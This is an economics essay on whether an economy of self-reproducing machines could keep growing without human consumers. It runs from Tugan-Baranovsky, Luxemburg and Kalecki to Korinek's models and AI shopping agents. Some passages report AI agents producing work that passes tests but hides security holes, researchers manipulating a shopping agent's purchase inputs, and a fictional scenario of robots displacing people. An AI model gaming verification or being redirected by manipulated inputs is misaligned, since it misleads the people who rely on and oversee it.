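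In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek compares a future in which robots and computers are easy to reproduce with life before the Industrial Revolution. Land was scarce then, and population could grow to fill it, so land was valuable and labour was cheap. In such a future, he expects land, raw materials and perhaps energy to become more valuable relative to robots and computers.

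That would also weaken Restrepo's reassuring result about wages. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so their total wages couldn't end up lower. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for other scarce resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own those resources too and would gain in rent what they lost in wages. But the rent goes only to landowners, and a worker without land would have to outbid the machines for a place to grow food.

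## Would anyone invest with no consumer at the end?

The steel and robot companies can grow by 25% a year without consumers, but only if they reinvest their whole surplus. Von Neumann's mathematics does not show that they would, and people have disputed the question since long before robots existed.

### The king and the last worker

In *New Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1819, the Swiss economist J.C.L. Simonde de Sismondi imagined the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all the country's work. He was mocking Ricardo's claim that if a nation's rents and profits stayed the same, it did not matter whether it had ten million people or twelve. By that reasoning, Sismondi thought, it would not matter if everyone but the king disappeared.

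The joke depends on a view of what economics is for. Sismondi, in *Political Economy* (1815), had defined the subject as the study of how government can help the greatest number of people share in the highest physical happiness. He excluded anything that did not affect human happiness in the long run, so the king's automata would hardly count. This objection concerns the purpose of such an economy and doesn't explain why the machines would stop. It is harder to explain why the king would keep turning the crank once he had everything he wanted.

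Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire who first published his theory in 1894, described a similar economy in a passage that Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps them all running. The machines make new machines and whatever the owners want to consume. If the owners decide to consume less, the economy produces more coal and iron instead, then uses them to produce still more the next year, until the deposits run out. Tugan-Baranovsky conceded that this might sound like nonsense but insisted it was true.

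He reasoned that a machine needs supplies just as a worker does. When it replaces a worker, demand for food and clothing falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises. As long as companies produce everything in the right proportions, all of it sells, and slumps happen only when the proportions are wrong. He also had some evidence, since mining and machine making were growing faster than the industries that supplied consumers in every industrial country.

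In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg thought the argument was circular. Marx had drawn up tables showing how much each branch of industry would have to sell to the others for an economy to grow. Tugan-Baranovsky copied the tables with different figures, found that they balanced, and concluded that real economies would balance too. Luxemburg wrote that such growth could continue as long as "ink and paper do not run out". Her objection would also apply to anyone who treated the steel and robot example as evidence of what companies would do.

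Luxemburg also disputed his evidence, arguing that the growing share of machinery shows that workers are becoming more productive. She expected it to grow even faster under socialism, where production would exist to serve people. She regarded his theory as a revival of Say's law, the doctrine that production creates its own demand, so that too much of one good only means too little of another.

She reached an equally extreme conclusion, that a purely capitalist economy could not grow unless it found customers outside itself, such as peasants or people in less developed countries. Readers usually take her to mean that workers are too poor to buy what they make. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, argues instead that she was describing a failure of investment. That reading makes her argument more relevant to an economy without workers.

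Bukharin's criticism was that Tugan-Baranovsky had treated two different cases as one. If coal and iron serve only to make more coal and iron, production has nothing to do with human life, and the last worker might as well be idle. If they also go into textile machines and breweries, more machines will eventually produce far more cloth and beer, and there will be a crash unless somebody buys them. Factories make specific machines, such as looms or brewing vats, which are good for only one thing.

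This is a fair description of the economy that Tugan-Baranovsky lived in, where long supply chains could hide the consumer. In a passage that Luxemburg quotes, the German Marxist Karl Kautsky pointed out that hundreds of firms may contribute to a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton to port. But a machine-only economy is Bukharin's other case, which he dismissed as pointless, and being pointless would not stop it from growing. He conceded that such a closed circle could never suffer general overproduction, because too much iron would mean too little coal.

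### Why the surplus might not sell

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki assessed the dispute in *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg* (1967). He agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that capitalism exists to make profits and that producing coal and steel is as justified as producing bread if it is profitable. He also accepted that an economy can sell everything it makes, however little people consume, if investment is high enough. But he argued that Tugan-Baranovsky mistook this possibility for what actually happens, and never showed why capitalists would invest that much.

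Kalecki thought Luxemburg was wrong to imagine capitalists deciding together whether to invest. In her account, they look ahead, see no final market for the surplus, and so see no reason to invest. Kalecki replied that capitalists "certainly do not invest as a class", and that if they did, they might do exactly what Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed.

Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, two economists who worked separately in the 1930s and 1940s, provided a simple way to calculate how much investment is enough. For an economy to sell everything it can produce, it has to grow at this rate:

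required growth = share of output saved ÷ capital needed per unit of output

The steel and robot companies start with capital worth 1,040 tonnes of steel. Their net output, which is what they make beyond replacing what they use up, is 20 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, together worth 260 tonnes. Since nobody consumes, the share saved is 1. The economy needs 4 units of capital per unit of net output, so the required growth rate is 25%.

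Now suppose the companies expect to grow by only 20%. They buy 208 worth of additional steel and robots, and the remaining 52, made up of 4 robots and 20 tonnes of steel, goes unsold. There is too much of both at once, so Bukharin conceded too much. His seesaw works if companies swap steel directly for robots, because then nobody can sell without also buying, but a company that sells for money can keep the money.

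Robots pile up in the yard because the industry planned to expand too slowly, but a manager who sees them will probably conclude that it expanded too quickly. If the companies respond by planning for 15% growth the next year, they will have a net output of 312 and buy only 187 of it, leaving another 125 unsold on top of the original 52. An error in the other direction also grows. Companies that planned for 30% growth in the first year would try to buy 312 when only 260 was available, and the shortage would encourage them to order even more. Economists call this Harrod's instability problem.

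Kalecki gives an example of an economy that has workers and consumers. Capital grows by 4% a year and another 3% of it wears out, so capitalists have to invest 7% of its value each year. Kalecki says they do this only because they have done it for some time and it has worked. If they become willing to invest only 6%, orders for machinery fall by about 14% relative to capital. Profits fall too, then employment, and then workers' spending. Capitalists then no longer want to invest even 6%. The economy could recover, but it won't necessarily return to 4% growth, and it may just fluctuate around zero growth.

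An accounting rule explains why pessimism is so hard to disprove. In an essay of 1968, Kalecki showed that if workers spend everything they earn, and there is no government or foreign trade, then:

profits = investment + owners' consumption

With no consumption, profits equal investment. If the steel and robot companies together buy 260 worth of new capital, they earn 260 from sales, which is a 25% return. If they buy 208, they earn 208, or 20%. So whichever of these returns the companies expect, they will get it if they all invest accordingly. One company can't escape the lower return by investing more than the rest, because a steelmaker that expands by 25% while its customers expand by 20% will be left with unsold steel.

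Followers of Say would reply that prices and interest rates should fix this. If companies want to borrow less than lenders offer, interest rates will fall until expansion looks attractive again. This may well work for a small shortfall, as long as managers still believe they can earn 25%. But if poor sales have convinced them that they will earn only 10%, they have no reason to borrow at 12%. Cutting all prices wouldn't help either, because costs would also fall.

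Kalecki thought inventions could sustain growth even without Luxemburg's outside customers, because a company that invests in better equipment expects to beat those that invested earlier. But he warned that this might not be enough to keep all the existing equipment in use. Similarly, a continual supply of better robot designs would give companies a reason to order new robots, but would not ensure that the orders add up to 260.

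### What an outside buyer would add

Even when outside customers exist, they matter less than Luxemburg supposed. Kalecki pointed out that selling goods abroad absorbs a surplus only as far as exports exceed imports, because imports draw spending away from domestic goods. Government orders for weapons also help, but not if the government pays for them by taxing workers, who then have less to spend. *Short Note on the Supermultiplier* (2020) adds consumer credit to these sources of demand and connects Kalecki's essay with Harrod's problem. In the theory it describes, companies invest to keep up with expected sales, and long-run growth depends on spending that does not itself add to productive capacity.

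For the steel and robot companies, the theory reduces to this:

net output = outside spending ÷ (1 − capital per unit of output × growth rate)

At 20% growth, the denominator is 1 − 4 × 0.2, or 0.2, so outside spending of 52 supports a net output of 260. If somebody bought the unsold 52 and then bought 20% more every year, the companies' cautious plans would be exactly right. With no outside spending, the only output consistent with 20% growth is zero, while at 25% growth the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so any level of output is possible. The loop can therefore sustain itself only at 25% growth, and nothing in the theory pulls it back to that rate if growth departs from it.

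The outside buyer doesn't need a good use for the steel, as long as it keeps spending regardless of how well the companies expect to do. A government could make the steel into tanks or drop it in the sea. Kalecki remarked that an economy that keeps people employed by producing weapons is even more absurd than one that produces machines to make machines. A machine that bought things for itself would serve equally well as the outside buyer.

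### A rule to reinvest everything

Software might in effect make companies invest as a class, which Kalecki thought capitalists would never do. If every company ran a program that spent all the company's profit on new equipment, there would be buyers for the 52. The *Short Note* considers a tacit pact among capitalists that would have the same effect, but does not expect them to keep it. That seems right for people, since each of them would want to stop buying as soon as sales looked poor, but a program could be written to ignore sales.

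So a shared rule can solve the problem of too little total spending, but only if nearly every company follows it. Suppose companies that earn a fifth of all profits save theirs as cash, while the rest reinvest whatever they earned the year before. Net investment falls from 260 to 208, which reduces profits to 208 and the next year's investment to 166. Net investment keeps shrinking by a fifth every year until companies are only replacing worn-out robots and the economy stops growing.

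The rule also has to specify what to buy. Even a small excess of steel can throw the two companies off course if they insist on using it, so a good rule would spend all the money without using all the goods. It would also have to adjust purchases constantly as prices and stocks changed. Managers do roughly this now, and an AI system might do it better, but this is much more complicated than "reinvest".

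Hoarded cash would do no harm if somebody lent it to a company that wanted to expand. But a lender has to consider whether the borrower can repay, and in a loop this depends on whether other borrowers keep spending. Suppose a company borrows 100 at 25% interest to buy robots, and then the economy, and the company with it, grows by only 20%. The company has 120 at the end of the year and owes 125. A lender that cares about losses will lend less next time. Taking the robots as security won't protect it much, because the only possible buyers are other companies in the same loop, which will be short of money for the same reason.

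A farsighted lender might refuse to lend even when business was good. If everyone knew that the ore would run out in 2100, and nobody wanted robots for anything else, then robots finished in 2100 would be worthless. No one would finance them, so the steel made in 2099 would have no buyer, and neither would the robots made before that. In principle, the same reasoning rules out investment in every earlier year, back to the present. In practice, nobody would know the date, and people make many investments despite similar reasoning. But an economy with consumers is safer from this problem, because somebody will want what is left at the end.

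Lenders could also follow a fixed rule and keep lending whatever happened. The loop would then never run short of money, but lenders could no longer cut off companies that waste steel on bad robots. A rule that guaranteed every sale would also fund a lot of waste, and too much waste would eventually use up the surplus that growth depends on. This seems to me a more serious weakness in the third premise than the absence of a consumer.

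The problem would largely disappear if one company owned every mine and factory. It could send steel from one division to another without selling it, and it would not need a lender. Tugan-Baranovsky similarly said that in a planned economy, supply would not exceed demand however little people consumed, provided the planners knew what was needed and could move labour and capital freely. So it is easier to explain why a single planner with a fixed target would keep investing than why separate companies would, when each is waiting to see whether the others will buy.

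### When wages disappear

So far these companies have had no workers to lose as customers. A real economy would start with billions of people who spend their wages on what it makes, and replacing them could cause a slump long before a self-sufficient loop formed. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published such a scenario, written as if in 2028. In it, AI makes companies much more productive, but the office workers it replaces stop spending. Citrini called the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate through the rest of the economy.

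The phrase is a little misleading, because every sale is income for somebody. If a company sells as much as before but pays less in wages, the difference goes to its owners, lenders or suppliers. Demand falls only if they neither spend nor invest the money.

Alex Imas works through that case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, beginning with an example he credits to the economist Tom Cunningham. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income, so demand falls to the 200 items a day that the owners want. The machines could produce 10,000, but there is no reason to make more than 200.

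His numerical version uses the fact that workers tend to spend more of any additional income than owners do. Workers spend 90% of it and owners 20%. There is also some baseline consumption that doesn't depend on income. Total output is then:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of extra income spent)

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Average share of extra income spent | 62% | 23.5% |
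| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | about 52 |

In the example, prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. Most of the income has moved to owners, who save most of it. Output falls by nearly half even though the economy could produce much more than before.

The result depends heavily on Imas's explicit assumption that investment is fixed at zero, so the owners' savings drop out of demand. If companies borrowed those savings and invested 36.5 a year, output would still be 100. With the same baseline of 40, output would start to fall once labour's share dropped below about 57%, well before full automation. We can learn little from either result about a machine-only economy, where all demand is investment.

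Imas then adds investment to the model. Companies decide how much to invest based on expected demand and the cost of borrowing, and interest rates can't fall below some floor, perhaps because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss. Before AI, investment is 15% of output. Once labour's share has collapsed, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless companies find many more profitable things to invest in. Output instead drops to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion.

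But self-reproducing machines might be those profitable things. Binder's fastest growth rates require companies to invest the entire surplus, so investing half of output would be modest by comparison. Imas and Binder therefore assume different answers to the question that divided Luxemburg from Tugan-Baranovsky. Companies have plenty to invest in if they expect other companies to buy robots, but not if they expect only people to buy things. A reader of Imas's essay raised a related objection, that somebody has to build the automatic coconut harvester, and concluded that wages would survive. That is true unless machines build the harvester too.

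Imas answers his title with "Probably not". He expects labour's share to fall more slowly and by less than in his example. He doubts that rich people will run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. New products would also give companies a reason to invest. Governments would probably act before output fell that far, for instance by giving every citizen a share in a national investment fund. He still thinks that weak demand could slow growth. These are good reasons to doubt Ghost GDP too, but most of them depend on people remaining customers, so they don't make growth without consumers any more likely.

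Too little saving can also shrink an economy, as Imas explains using a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, young people save out of their wages, and their savings pay for the economy's machinery. Software that lasts longer raises national income by 7.8% at first, but as old code accumulates, companies need fewer programmers and wages fall. People then save less, the stock of machinery falls by 65%, and national income ends up 4.2% lower than at the start. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. A company that automatically reinvested its profits would avoid this problem because its capital would not depend on anyone's wages.

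### Why companies might do it anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies may keep laying off workers even if they notice that layoffs are destroying their own market. It cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

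In the model, several identical companies sell to the same market, and each decides how many of its jobs to automate. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the job for 30, saving the company 70. The laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 70. If they spent half of their income on the industry's products, each layoff costs the industry 35 in sales. With ten companies, the one that made the layoff loses only 3.50, and its competitors lose the other 31.50.

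Companies automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job is harder to automate. If the additional cost rises steadily from zero for the first job to 100 for the last, each company will automate 66.5% of its jobs, although together they would earn the most by stopping at 35%. Each company will automate 66.5% even if it knows this, because that is its most profitable choice whatever the others do. A company with no competitors would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss itself, so more competition makes the excess automation worse.

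An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason, as each company would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a universal basic income would support people's living standards without changing the incentive to automate. They propose taxing each automated job by the amount other companies lose from it, which is 31.50 in this example. Companies would then stop automating at 35%.

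The argument convincingly explains why companies might knowingly damage their own market, but it does not show that production would collapse. In the basic model, every company keeps making the same amount, and the loss of customers lowers prices and profits instead. Owners in that model also spend nothing on the industry's products, although the conclusion holds in a version where they spend some of their income there. More importantly, the trap affects only companies that sell to workers. A steelmaker whose customers are all robot makers loses almost no sales when it replaces its staff. The trap weakens as companies sell more to one another, so it might harm people during the shift to a machine-only economy without preventing that shift.

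In *Economics in the Age of AI* (2026), a column for a Japanese economic research institute, Kenta Ikeuchi considers what problems would remain after full automation. He treats the loss of wages as a problem of distribution. People would need another source of purchasing power, such as a basic income, for their preferences to count in the market. This framing is sensible because machines could keep producing whether or not people had that income, but the income would determine whether any of the output was for people.

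Spending on AI data centres in 2026 is the closest thing to investment far ahead of consumer demand. Large technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into buildings, chips and power supplies, mostly because they expect to sell computing power and AI services. They also fear having worse equipment than their rivals, the motive Kalecki thought could sustain growth without outside customers.

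Some of this demand is circular. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has bought stakes in AI companies that use its chips, so part of the money it invests can come back to it as sales. That looks a little like Alexander's loop, but the AI companies still expect to earn revenue from businesses and people outside the loop. If they expected half as much revenue, they would order fewer data centres, even if the chips worked perfectly and there was enough electricity to run them.

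## Can a machine be a customer?

The steel and robot companies could sell their surplus to a machine that bought things for itself, if a machine can be a customer. A seller needs a customer to have money or goods to pay with and some way of turning them into orders, such as a shopping list, a purchasing policy or a line of code. People who doubt that machines qualify usually think a customer also needs wants, feelings or legal standing.

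### From a heater to an AI with savings

A heater with a thermostat follows a rule that switches it on when the room falls below 19 degrees. The heater has no money, so the householder pays for the electricity and is the customer. Now suppose he gives the heater a prepaid account and a program that picks the cheapest supplier. The heater would then order and pay for electricity itself, and the supplier would earn as much as it does from a person who buys electricity because he dislikes the cold.

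Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* lists four properties that make a computer system an intelligent agent: it acts autonomously, senses its surroundings, acts on them and has a goal. A thermostat arguably has all four, so this definition is easy to meet, but a thermostat has no account to buy things with.

A data centre has a rule for what to buy and, through the company that owns it, money to spend. It buys electricity to sell computing, so its demand for electricity is derived from the demand for computing. The power station gets paid whether or not anyone enjoys the electricity itself.

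A charitable foundation shows that the money need not belong to any living person. If a shipowner leaves his fortune to a foundation for maintaining lighthouses, it will go on buying paint and lamps long after his death, although it has no feelings about lighthouses. Anton Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, puts non-profits in the same class as governments, churches and corporations, all of which use resources to maintain and enlarge themselves while their members or shareholders have only limited control. Still, a foundation has human trustees, who can reinterpret its purpose, and it can legally own property and sign contracts.

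A computer virus uses computing power and electricity despite having no legal standing. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, gives viruses as an example of taking resources outside the market, and points out that this requires neither consciousness nor a soul. But a virus is not a customer, because somebody else pays for what it uses. Legal standing matters for buying because sellers want to keep the money and have somebody to sue if something goes wrong. A virus with some cryptocurrency might manage to rent a server for an hour, but it would have much more trouble buying a steelworks on credit.

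An AI that kept what it earned would not need anyone to refill its account. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends to their creators, and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. The story is meant as a warning, not a forecast, and it assumes that the law would let robots own things. Unlike the heater, which stops buying when the householder stops paying, these robots can go on buying as long as someone, including another robot, pays for their work.

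The only wants a buyer needs are targets it acts to meet, like a thermostat's set temperature, and it doesn't need feelings. For any purchase that depends on trust, the buyer or its owner must also have legal standing.

### People and machines in one model

Economists usually treat people as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects that firms invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. Both supply work, and their numbers grow or shrink depending on how much they absorb. As he told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. His model can describe an entity as maximising either its satisfaction or its growth with the same mathematics, so he doesn't have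 to settle whether a machine wants anything.

The central equation is:

human absorption + machine absorption = output made with human labour, machine labour and a fixed factor

The fixed factor is something like land or energy, which nobody can produce more of.

Something can absorb goods without buying them. Korinek's example is horses, which ate oats and pulled ploughs for centuries. Farmers bought the oats, and they had no reason to keep buying oats after tractors made horses useless on farms.

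His simplest version has one good and machines that can replace people in any job. Suppose an island has 300 units of land, and

output = √(land × work)

Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. In the model, as in Thomas Malthus's theory, population grows when people have more than they need and shrinks when they have less. With no machines, the island supports 300 people.

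If a machine also did one unit of work and needed one unit of output as upkeep, the island would still support only 300 people and machines in total, so every machine would take the place of a person. If a machine does four units of work for the same upkeep, several combinations become possible:

| People | Machines | Output | Share of land rent going to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
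| 400 | 200 | 600 | 100% |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | 56% |
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0% |

The first 200 machines help people, since they produce enough beyond their own upkeep to feed another 100 people. After that, the land is so crowded that each extra machine produces less than it uses, which leaves less for people. The frontier runs from the second row to the last, and along it, having more machines requires having fewer people.

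Machines help people at all only if they are productive enough. The condition is:

labour's share of income × machine work per unit of upkeep > human work per unit of upkeep

Labour here includes machine labour, and its share on the island is a half. With 300 people already working the land, another unit of work adds only half a unit of output, so a machine has to do more than two units of work per unit of upkeep.

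The last column of the table shows what determines the island's position on the frontier. In the second row, competitive markets would pay the machines 200, just enough to cover their upkeep. People would earn only 100 in wages, plus 300 in land rent. Korinek says this could mean either that people own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". In the last row, the machines earn 600 for their work but need 1,200, so they depend on the land rent too. A machine could be free to sell its labour and buy what it liked, and people would still be well off if they kept the land.

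The last row is also Korinek's machine-only economy. He describes it as functioning well and rejects as a "fallacy" the idea that the economy needs people to provide demand. If human absorption is zero, machine absorption equals output. When ore ran short, the steel and robot companies needed another use for their surplus. Korinek's example solves that problem because the machines multiply until their upkeep uses all the output.

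But with no people on the island, a profit-seeking owner would build only 300 of those 1,200 machines, because each one after that needs more upkeep than it adds in output. The 300 machines produce 600, which leaves a surplus of 300 after upkeep. The economy reaches 1,200 machines only if the machines act as customers and spend that surplus on multiplying for its own sake, as a growing population would.

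The model also assumes that somebody absorbs everything the economy makes, which is what Kalecki said Tugan-Baranovsky had failed to show. Korinek shows that a machine-only economy is feasible in that it would produce enough to maintain its machines, but not that separate companies would keep placing orders.

Korinek also concludes that if machines keep getting more productive, the value of human labour and the human population will both fall toward zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the rent, as in the second row; machines have no use for any of the resources that go into human goods; or machines need something only human labour can help make, in which case material closure is incomplete. The population claim depends on Malthus's assumption that people have more children whenever they can afford them, which fits rich countries badly. But people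 who can't afford food will die whatever the birth rate, so the danger to them doesn't depend on the assumption.

Korinek tried applying the framework to the US national accounts for 2018. He counted consumption (68% of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18%) as machine absorption, and government spending (17%) as shared. The total exceeds 100% because the United States imports more than it exports. He thinks this badly understates what machines absorb, because most of their supplies count as intermediate goods. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in. And nearly all the machines have owners who expect to benefit, so the figures measure where resources go, not how much machines buy for themselves.

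### When agents keep some of the output

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an AI that buys for itself. The AI owns capital, spends part of what it produces on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People own nothing and live on revenue from a tax on the AI's capital.

Suppose the AI starts the year with 100, produces 150, and spends 30 of that on its own goals. If the government takes 4% of the remaining 120, people get 4.8 and the AI keeps 115.2 for next year. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their basic model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. If people are less willing to wait for a larger harvest, the best rate rises to about 11% in one of their examples.

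In this model, people can live quite well beside a machine that spends on itself, because they get a share of something that grows very fast. But this result depends on the model's assumption that a government can still collect the tax.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at agents that absorb resources because nobody has checked their work properly. An agent might write software that passes every test but has a hidden security hole, or run a hedge fund that makes steady profits by taking risks that don't show up until the fund collapses. The economy has used real resources to produce something that only looks useful. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", and they measure the resource leak as follows:

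leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of agents' work that people can verify) × quantity of agents' work

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents follow what people intended. Either perfect alignment or complete verification would reduce the leak to zero. The leak then reduces how much the economy can add to its capital:

net investment = output − human consumption − leak − wear and tear

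Suppose output is 200, people consume 150, wear and tear is 30, and agents do 100 worth of work. If alignment is 0.9 and people can verify 60% of the work, the leak is 4 and net investment is 16. If alignment drops to 0.5 and people can verify only 20%, the leak is 40. People then have to consume less, or the capital stock shrinks by 20 a year, even though output as statisticians measure it still looks fine.

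Catalini and colleagues think this could happen because AI lowers the cost of doing work faster than the cost of checking it. Companies also stop training the junior staff who would have become expert checkers, and using AI to check AI may not help much if both make the same mistakes. But the leak could stay small if spending on verification and safety research keeps up. Output would then grow fast enough to supply the agents and still raise human consumption.

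Whether the leak is harmful depends partly on how much weight society gives to the agents' welfare. Catalini and colleagues call a weight of zero the parasite view, under which the leak is pure loss. A weight of one is the successor view, under which the leak is the next generation's consumption, and even the end of human consumption could be acceptable if the agents benefited enough.

The successor view doesn't fit its own examples very well. A security hole isn't anybody's consumption, and a hedge fund's collapse wouldn't make its trading program better off. Spending would benefit agents only if it went to something good for them and they were capable of having a good or bad life. The leak also subtracts from the capital stock, whereas purchases in a self-reproducing economy, such as a mining company buying another robot, add to it. A large enough leak would stop a machine-only economy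 from growing, just as butlers and garden furniture slowed down the steel and robot companies.

### Must a purchase serve someone's purpose?

Somebody who agrees with Marshall could accept all this and still say that a machine's purchase is only derived demand, because it serves some person's purpose. The data centre buys electricity because its owner's shareholders want an income, and even the lighthouse foundation spends its money as the shipowner wished.

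This is true of every machine that exists now, since people built them all for some reason. But it only explains why the spending began, and a machine can keep following a rule after the person who set it has died. If the owner of the heater dies, the heater will go on buying electricity for an empty house. The electricity company has reason to check how much money is left in the account, but not whether anyone is enjoying the warmth.

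The account will eventually run out, which makes the objection stronger than it first appears. The foundation lasts longer than the heater because it has investments, but those investments pay dividends only because companies sell things, at present mostly to people or to firms that supply people. A spending rule can easily outlive the person who wrote it, but to outlive all human customers it needs income from other machines that also keep spending. The question is then again whether enough companies would follow such rules at once, which is a problem of coordination rather than purpose.

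People also notice when a purchase has stopped making sense. Trustees might stop buying lamps for a lighthouse that ships no longer use, whereas a machine following a fixed rule would keep ordering them. But a supplier can stay in business on wasteful orders as long as it gets paid.

### What AI agents can buy now

Today's AI agents resemble the heater much more than the foundation. In June 2026 Visa announced that it had put its payment network inside ChatGPT, so the chatbot could buy things from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. Users link their own cards, as Ortutay and Sweet report in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026). A customer might ask for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT would find a pair and pay for it. Users would be able to cap spending, restrict merchants and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*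 (2026).

Visa expects people to approve most of their AI agents' purchases at first. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, imagined that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" The person would then no longer approve each purchase, but the agent would still be spending their money. OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping through ChatGPT lasted only until March 2026. It made errors, and because of its 4% fee, few merchants adopted it.

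Banks disagree about whether to let AI agents use customers' cards. In November 2026, Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reported that agents could use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the cardholder agreed, while JPMorgan Chase was blocking them. All four banks had restricted agents' access to customers' deposit accounts. Agents were still making few card purchases. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* explains that the payments company Stripe gets some of these purchases through by issuing a virtual card that works once.

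India is planning something similar for groceries and other small purchases, with a registry of approved agents. Sakhuja's *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* describes an agent that restocks a household for up to ₹3,000 a week and chooses the seller itself. She wants every such permission to specify a purpose, a spending limit, an expiry date and the kinds of shop allowed, and she wants users to be able to cancel it instantly.

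Agents can also buy for companies. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web services and advertising for a launch. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that such agents won't need money of their own, since permission to spend the company's money is enough. That seems right for almost anything a company would want an agent to do.

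Some of the infrastructure would suit more independent buyers. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* describes x402, a shared standard that lets a program pay for an online service in the same exchange that delivers it. Natural, a new company, has raised $30 million to provide agents with wallets, accounts and cards. But it ties each agent to a verified legal identity, so even an agent with its own wallet is linked to a person or organization.

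These arrangements are weaker at showing whether an agent did what its user wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google has a system of digitally signed records that show what the user asked for, what the agent put in the basket and what it paid. But Thoughtworks reports that researchers manipulated the information the agent used to choose a purchase. It also warns that ten purchases, each within the rules, can together leave a company dependent on a single supplier without anyone there having decided on it.

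## Who would own the machines?

Nearly every AI agent that shops today spends a person's money or a company's, and people usually own the company. Anyone arguing for the possibility of an economy without people has to explain how that ownership would end.

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander reasoned that people would be the "stockholders of last resort". In his view, people must have funded the first company, so even if that company invested in others, and those invested in others again, the chain of shareholders would eventually lead back to a person. He wasn't certain, though, and added "is this right?" in brackets.

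In a 2016 Econlib review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by copies of human minds, the reviewer thought these workers would "dominate" people no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. If the reviewer was right, the prospect is fairly comfortable. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns part of a robot factory needs the shares and a legal system that enforces her claim to them, but she doesn't need to know how to build a robot.

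### If people own the ore

Robert Murphy, an American free-market economist, replied to Alexander the following month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education. He thought Alexander had unknowingly assumed that the iron ore belonged to nobody or to one of the two companies in the loop. If people own the ore, robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without their permission. If robots began to fill the solar system, Murphy's remedy would be to assign property rights in space. He compared a runaway loop to overgrazing on public land, which happens because no owner has a reason to stop it.

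He also raised two objections that he called quibbles. One was that the loop would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but it wouldn't if it had fuel or sunlight. The other was that the price of steel in terms of robots could stay constant only if the business earned nothing, but the steel and robot companies both earn 25% at a constant price.

The argument about ore is much better. When ore is scarce, a mine owner can charge the steel and robot companies their entire surplus as rent, so people who owned only the mines could live very well as long as they kept them. But Murphy accepted that machines would control whatever they acquired by selling goods and services to the original human owners, and they could acquire mines this way.

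When Murphy (2016) repeated the argument on his blog in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, a reader objected that very efficient robots could use their earnings to buy the land and raw materials, while people gradually used up their capital and ended up living on charity. Nobody would have stolen anything or broken a contract. Murphy answered by comparing the robots to slaves. Robots start out as property, he argued, so they can own nothing unless an owner chooses to free them.

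That is a good answer to Alexander's worry that a loop might form by accident. It is less reassuring about the result, because thousands of owners could each make such a choice for their own reasons without any of them deciding how much of the world's wealth machines should own. Another reader doubted that property rights in space would help, since the robots that arrived first would be best placed to claim and defend the orbits.

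### Companies that nobody owns

Alexander's chain of shareholders may never reach a person, because ownership can run in a circle, as demand does in his stable loop.

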